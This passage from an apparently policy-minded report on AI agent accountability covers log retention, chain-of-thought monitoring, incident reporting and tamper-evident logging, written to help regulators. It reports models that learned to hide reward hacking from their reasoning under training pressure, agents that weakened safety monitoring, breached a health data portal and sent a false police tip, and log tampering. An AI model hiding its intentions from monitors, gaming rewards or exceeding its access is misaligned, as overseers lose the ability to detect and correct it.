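The message is essential, though, if someone later suspects that it contained a hidden instruction. Pellworth could store a fingerprint of the text, a short code that changes if the text does. It could then confirm that a copy produced later was genuine, but if nobody had kept a copy, it could not use the fingerprint to learn what the message said.

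A legislature could therefore set different retention periods for different parts of the log. Companies might keep the fields about actions and approvals for five years, and the full text of messages, prompts and memory for six months, or longer if an incident was under investigation. This would protect most customers' privacy, but a company could delete the text it needed to explain an incident before discovering the incident. For example, if it took seven months to discover that a planted instruction had led its agent to make a payment, it would still have a record of the payment but not the text of the instruction.

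### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning looks like the best evidence of why an agent did something. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 study of OpenAI's o3-mini, found that reading the chain of thought could be far more effective for catching cheating on coding tasks than watching the model's actions and outputs alone. GPT-4o, a weaker model, did the reading, which suggested that weaker models might help people supervise stronger ones.

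The study then used the same kind of monitor during training to penalise models whose reasoning showed an intention to cheat. A little of this pressure helped, but with too much, the models kept cheating and learned to hide their intentions.

Google later created similar pressure by accident. During training, a model sometimes earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task, such as making a test pass without fixing the fault, which researchers call reward hacking. In one small training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the incident, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

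Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of work at the start of training, and that number rose by the same 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
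|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a fall of more than half, while the actual number of shortcuts rose by a quarter. The 61% refers to words. On these assumptions, the model openly discussed only about 10% fewer shortcuts, but it used far fewer incriminating words.

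In a comparable run, Google kept the reasoning from affecting the reward, and the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and no Google product came from it, so the effect could be larger or smaller in other models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

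The finding makes an admission in a model's reasoning much better evidence than silence. If Pellworth's agent wrote "the message tells me to use another card, so I will", investigators would have a strong lead to check against the payment service's record. They would learn little if it wrote nothing suspicious. Ren and colleagues place an agent's stated reasoning at the bottom of their ranking of evidence, alongside what a company's managers tell an auditor about their own conduct.

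How useful the recorded reasoning is also depends on the model. Cheng points to a benchmark that measures how well models can control what they write in their chain of thought. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on it than any current model, but the benchmark didn't exist when Google released that model, so nobody knew this at the time. If a model can easily keep a subject out of its reasoning, investigators have less reason to trust the reasoning when the subject doesn't come up.

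The agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping, since even imperfect leads can save investigators weeks. But if officials fined a developer whenever its models wrote something incriminating, the developer could avoid fines by training the models to leave such things out of their reasoning. Laws against tampering with records would not apply, because the evidence would never have been written down. Officials could reduce this incentive by basing penalties on what an agent did. They could also require developers to disclose whether any reward or penalty during training had depended on the reasoning.

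### Having a record and reading it in time

An AI agent's actions can go unnoticed or unreported for months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

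In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. Fortune reported in October that the police had called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Both companies could eventually describe what their agents had done, so some record of each event had presumably survived. Keeping the records longer would not have helped Australia or Philadelphia, which needed someone at the company, or some software, to notice the event and tell them. The portal and the police site may have had their own records of the visits, but an official who sees an ordinary form submission has little reason to suspect that an AI agent sent it.

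The dates in the Medicare case don't show whether OpenAI found the breach late or found it early and reported it late. A law would have to deal with late discovery and late reporting separately. California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company that rarely reads its logs can report an incident long after it happens and still comply.

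Suppose a law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after discovering it. If an agent sent a false tip on 1 July and the company noticed on 1 September, it could wait until 4 September to tell the police. If the law also required the company to review every form its agents sent to a government website within 24 hours, the company would discover the false tip by 2 July and have to tell the police by 5 July.

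No company could review everything that quickly. If a company's agents took a million actions a day and software wrongly flagged one harmless action in 1,000, staff would face about 1,000 false alarms a day, which would take ten people checking 100 each. A rule limited to actions that are hard to undo or that affect outsiders, such as payments, messages and logins to other organisations' systems, would produce far fewer. The company would also have to prevent its agents from accessing the reviewing software. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two cases.

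## How tamper-evident logs work, and what they cannot prove

An agent that can weaken its own monitoring may also be able to alter the record of what it did. Ordinary agent logs give little protection against this. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found that most open-source agents write their logs to a simple text file, which a malicious add-on can overwrite. They then attacked four popular agents by sending them messages, as any outside contact could, and tampered with the log files of three, including IronClaw, whose developers had made security their main aim.

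A tamper-evident log doesn't stop anyone from changing an entry, but it lets a person who checks the log detect the change. Dai and colleagues found that there is usually no second record to compare the log with.

### From a hash to a chain

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a fixed-length code called the file's hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whether the file is a single word or a whole archive. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work back from a hash to a file they can't guess.

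If Pellworth, the online shop from the earlier example, hashed each log entry separately, someone could change an entry and simply replace its hash. A hash chain links the entries together:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, text of entry n)

H is the hash function. The table shows three log entries for a refund that went to the wrong card. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

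| Entry | Text | What the hash covers | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager tells the agent to refund order 4471 | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Supervisor approves €180 to the card ending 2210 | 7c1e and entry 2 | a94b |
| 3 | Payment service pays €180 to the card ending 6034 | a94b and entry 3 | 03df |

Suppose an employee changes "2210" to "6034" in entry 2, so that the payment looks authorised. An auditor who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets e652 instead of a94b, so the check fails. If the employee also replaces a94b with e652, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because entry 3's hash, 03df, depended on a94b.

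The employee can fix that too, by recalculating the hash of entry 3. The whole chain then passes. In a log of a million entries, the employee would have to recalculate every later hash, but a computer can do that in seconds. The chain alone therefore reveals changes by someone who can alter a few entries, but not by someone who controls the whole log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that auditors still have to trust a company that runs its own tamper-evident log.

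Depositing the final hash with an outsider solves this problem. If Pellworth had sent 03df to its accountant that evening, the accountant's copy would expose the change, because the rewritten chain would end in a different hash. The accountant wouldn't need to see or understand the log.

The deposit should also state how many entries the log contains. If someone cuts the last 50 entries off a chain, the rest is still a valid chain, and an auditor could mistake it for the complete log. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic material. The system can check its log against both a latest hash and an entry count held elsewhere, but the released software doesn't come with an outside party to hold them, so whoever installs it has to find one.

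### Hash trees

Proving that one entry belongs to a large log is awkward with a hash chain, because the auditor needs information about every later entry. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses a hash tree instead.

For a log with four entries, the company hashes each entry, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together. It hashes those two results together to produce a single hash, called the root, and deposits only the root.

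To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the text of entry 3, the hash of entry 4, and the joint hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines it with the hash of entry 4, combines the result with the joint hash, and compares the answer with the deposited root. The auditor never sees the text of the other three entries.

Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. Eight entries need three hashes, 1,024 need ten, and a little over a million need 20, or 640 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a proof of about 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

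The same structure can prove that Tuesday's log contains all of Monday's entries unchanged, without sending the entries again. It can also let an official check that a list is complete. Suppose each branch of Pellworth's tree is labelled with the largest refund below it. If the official asks for every refund above €1,000, Pellworth can show that it has not held back any that the log contains, because every branch it skips has a maximum of €1,000 or less. This works only if the labels are correct when the entries are added.

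Crosby and Wallach also use such labels for deletion. A company can remove old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it removed no others. This would suit a law that set different retention periods for different parts of a log.

### Forward integrity

An attacker may take over the computer that holds an honest owner's log. Forward integrity protects the entries written before the break-in. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee introduced the idea in 1997, and their *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001) covers the mathematics behind it more fully.

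The computer uses a secret key to calculate a code for each entry, and nobody without the key can produce that code. At regular intervals, such as every hour, the computer derives a new key from the old one with a one-way calculation, then erases the old key. A trusted outsider keeps a copy of the first key and can derive all the others to check the codes.

An attacker who breaks in at 3 p.m. finds only the 3 p.m. key. The attacker can forge entries from then on but can't derive the noon key, so any change to the noon entries will be detectable. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a low-computation method that also prevents the attacker from reading the earlier entries.

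This would help against an AI agent that gained control of its logging software halfway through a task, but it would do little against a dishonest company, which controlled the computer from the start and could have kept every key. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that whoever runs the log may be dishonest from the first entry, which is the safer assumption for a regulator.

### Agent Flight Recorder

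*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype for AI agents that combines a chain, a tree and outside deposits. The software records each action from the agent's proposal to its effect, including any approval, and adds it to a hash chain. After every 100 entries, it builds a tree and combines the root with the one from the previous batch. It then deposits the resulting 32 bytes on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single operator can easily rewrite because many independent computers maintain it.

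The contents stay with the company, which can encrypt each entry with a separate key. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three and read only them. But an auditor who obtained the key for a whole batch, for instance through a subpoena, could read every entry in it. The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because some vendors may forbid their customers to log it.

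The researchers tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten different places.

| Type of tampering | Detected with the chain alone | With the tree added | With deposits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing a different version of the log from some point on | 0% | 0% | 100% |

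The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later hash covered it. None of the versions raised a false alarm. The last row matters most to a regulator because it comes closest to what a company would do to replace its own records. These results mostly follow from the mathematics, so they are good evidence that the software works but not that it would catch the same share of tampering in real companies.

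The full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain text log. The difference wouldn't noticeably slow an agent that waits a second for a website to respond. About one event in 100 took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to prepare a deposit.

Deposits cost more than recording, and their cost depends on how often the company makes them. The table shows the cost for 100,000 events, at one per second.

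| Events per deposit | Time between deposits | Cost on Ethereum, a major blockchain | Cost on a cheaper network built on top of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the fees, which fluctuate. At those fees, a company whose agents took a million actions a day would pay about $23 a day to make a deposit every 100 events on the cheaper network. The researchers accept that an ordinary time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if both sides already agree on an auditor. A regulator could fill that role by receiving the deposits.

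The recorder also makes safety checks easier to find, a benefit that doesn't depend on hashes. When the researchers searched a plain log for a particular safety check, they got 79 matches, only one of which was right. The recorder stores such checks in a separate field, and a search of that field found the right one immediately.

### What a valid log leaves open

All of these methods compare a log with an earlier version of itself, so an entry that was false from the start passes every check. The false figure of 3 in Tamarack's test report, for example, would not break a hash chain. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to Aider, a harness for coding agents, and then made Aider write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its checks in all 28 runs, but a ledger kept outside the harness exposed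 the false logs every time.

Even a second recorder can store false information if the data is altered before reaching it. In another experiment, the researchers changed failing test results into passing ones before they reached either the model or the log, so the ledger of messages to the model contained the same false results. A separate record of the programs that had run still held the test program's own failure signal, and it revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. A regulator would therefore want the second record to come from as close to the event as possible, such as from the payment service itself.

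A valid log can also be incomplete. In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed and chained log lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which until the gateway also records which program sent each message.

Sequence numbers are a partial remedy, because a log that goes from entry 57 to entry 59 is missing an entry. But if the software never recorded an event, the next one it records becomes entry 58 and leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their recorder captures every event. They suggest letting agents reach their tools only through a gateway, running on hardware that can prove which software it is running. This would make it harder, though not impossible, for an agent or an employee to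 bypass the recorder.

A company can delete or rewrite anything until the first deposit. If Tamarack ran its pathogen test on 10 February and made its first deposit on 1 March, it had nearly three weeks to replace the transcripts. Automatic hourly deposits would cut this to an hour, if someone noticed when a deposit was late.

A developer could also run the test five times and deposit only the best result. To prevent this, a regulator could accept only tests that the developer registered with a deposit before starting them. Each of the four abandoned runs would then be on record.

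"Tamper-evidence requires auditing," as Crosby and Wallach put it, because a company that knows nobody will examine a deposit can safely rewrite the entries behind it. Software can compare every new deposit with the previous one, but people still have to read the contents to find entries that were false from the start. Suppose officials read a random 5% of batches. A company that had falsified 60 batches would escape detection only about 5% of the time, but Tamarack needs to falsify only one test, and a company that had falsified a single batch would escape 95% of the time.

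### Filing only the hashes

A regulator could require a company to file hashes of its records and keep the records themselves in case an official asks for them. This combines a very small filing duty with an ordinary retention duty.

Italy used this arrangement for taxes. Under an order of October 2010, businesses that stored their tax documents electronically had to send the tax agency, the Agenzia delle Entrate, a hash of the archive, a list of the documents covered, the location of the underlying data, and a time stamp. The rules were not simple to follow, and the agency took 25 pages to answer questions about them in its *Circolare N. 5/E* (2012).

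A filed hash proves that a file existed by the filing date and that the copy an official later receives is unchanged. If Tamarack filed a hash of its 200 transcripts on the day of release, it could not replace them with harmless invented ones before an inspection 14 months later. If it deleted the transcripts, the regulator would hold a hash with no matching file, which would be a clear trigger for an adverse inference.

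The hash would not reveal what the original transcripts contained, which limits how well it deters a dangerous release. In the earlier calculation, forging the transcripts cost Tamarack an expected $57 million, and the dangerous release earned it $100 million. A filed hash would raise the chance that an inspection exposed the forgery from 30% to 100%. With the same $200 million fine for tampering, the expected cost would rise to only $85 million, so the release would still be profitable. If the law also treated the mismatch as evidence of a failed test, and this restored the chance of the main fine to 80%, the expected cost would be $205 million.

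A developer could also file a hash of the model's weights so that an inspector can later confirm that the model in use is the one the developer tested. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) calls swapping in a different model "model switching" and gives the example of an insurance company that passes an audit with one model and then uses another on its customers.

A hash can reveal the contents of a short record. If Tamarack filed the hash of a record containing only its number of failures, anyone could hash every number from 0 to 200 and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random value to the record before hashing and keep that value secret until an inspection. Cryptographers call the result a commitment, because it hides the record but prevents the company from later substituting another. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*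 (2025) describes how an AI company could commit to its training data in this way and open the commitment for a regulator later.

The timing of the filings and any entry counts would still reveal some information. A sudden rise in test records, for example, could suggest to competitors that a release was near. But someone who broke into the regulator's archive would find no test results, prompts or weights, so this arrangement avoids much of the security risk of filing full documents.

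Filing the hashes would be easy, since one 32-byte hash every hour adds up to about 280 kilobytes a year. Keeping the originals is harder, because they must stay exactly as they were. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) identifies this as a major drawback of cryptographic methods, since a trivial change to the data produces a different hash. If Tamarack moved its transcripts to a new file format or removed one tester's name, the hash would no longer match, and an honest company could appear to have falsified its records. Hashing each transcript separately in a tree would limit the problem to the files that had changed.

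In all of these arrangements, the company calculates the hashes and so chooses which records to include. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose removing that choice by attaching devices to every cable that carries information in or out of an AI data centre. The devices would hash everything that passed, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a separate, privacy-preserving facility check it. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts. The design is meant to stop a developer from secretly sending out the results of undisclosed work, but it would not record work whose results never left the data centre.
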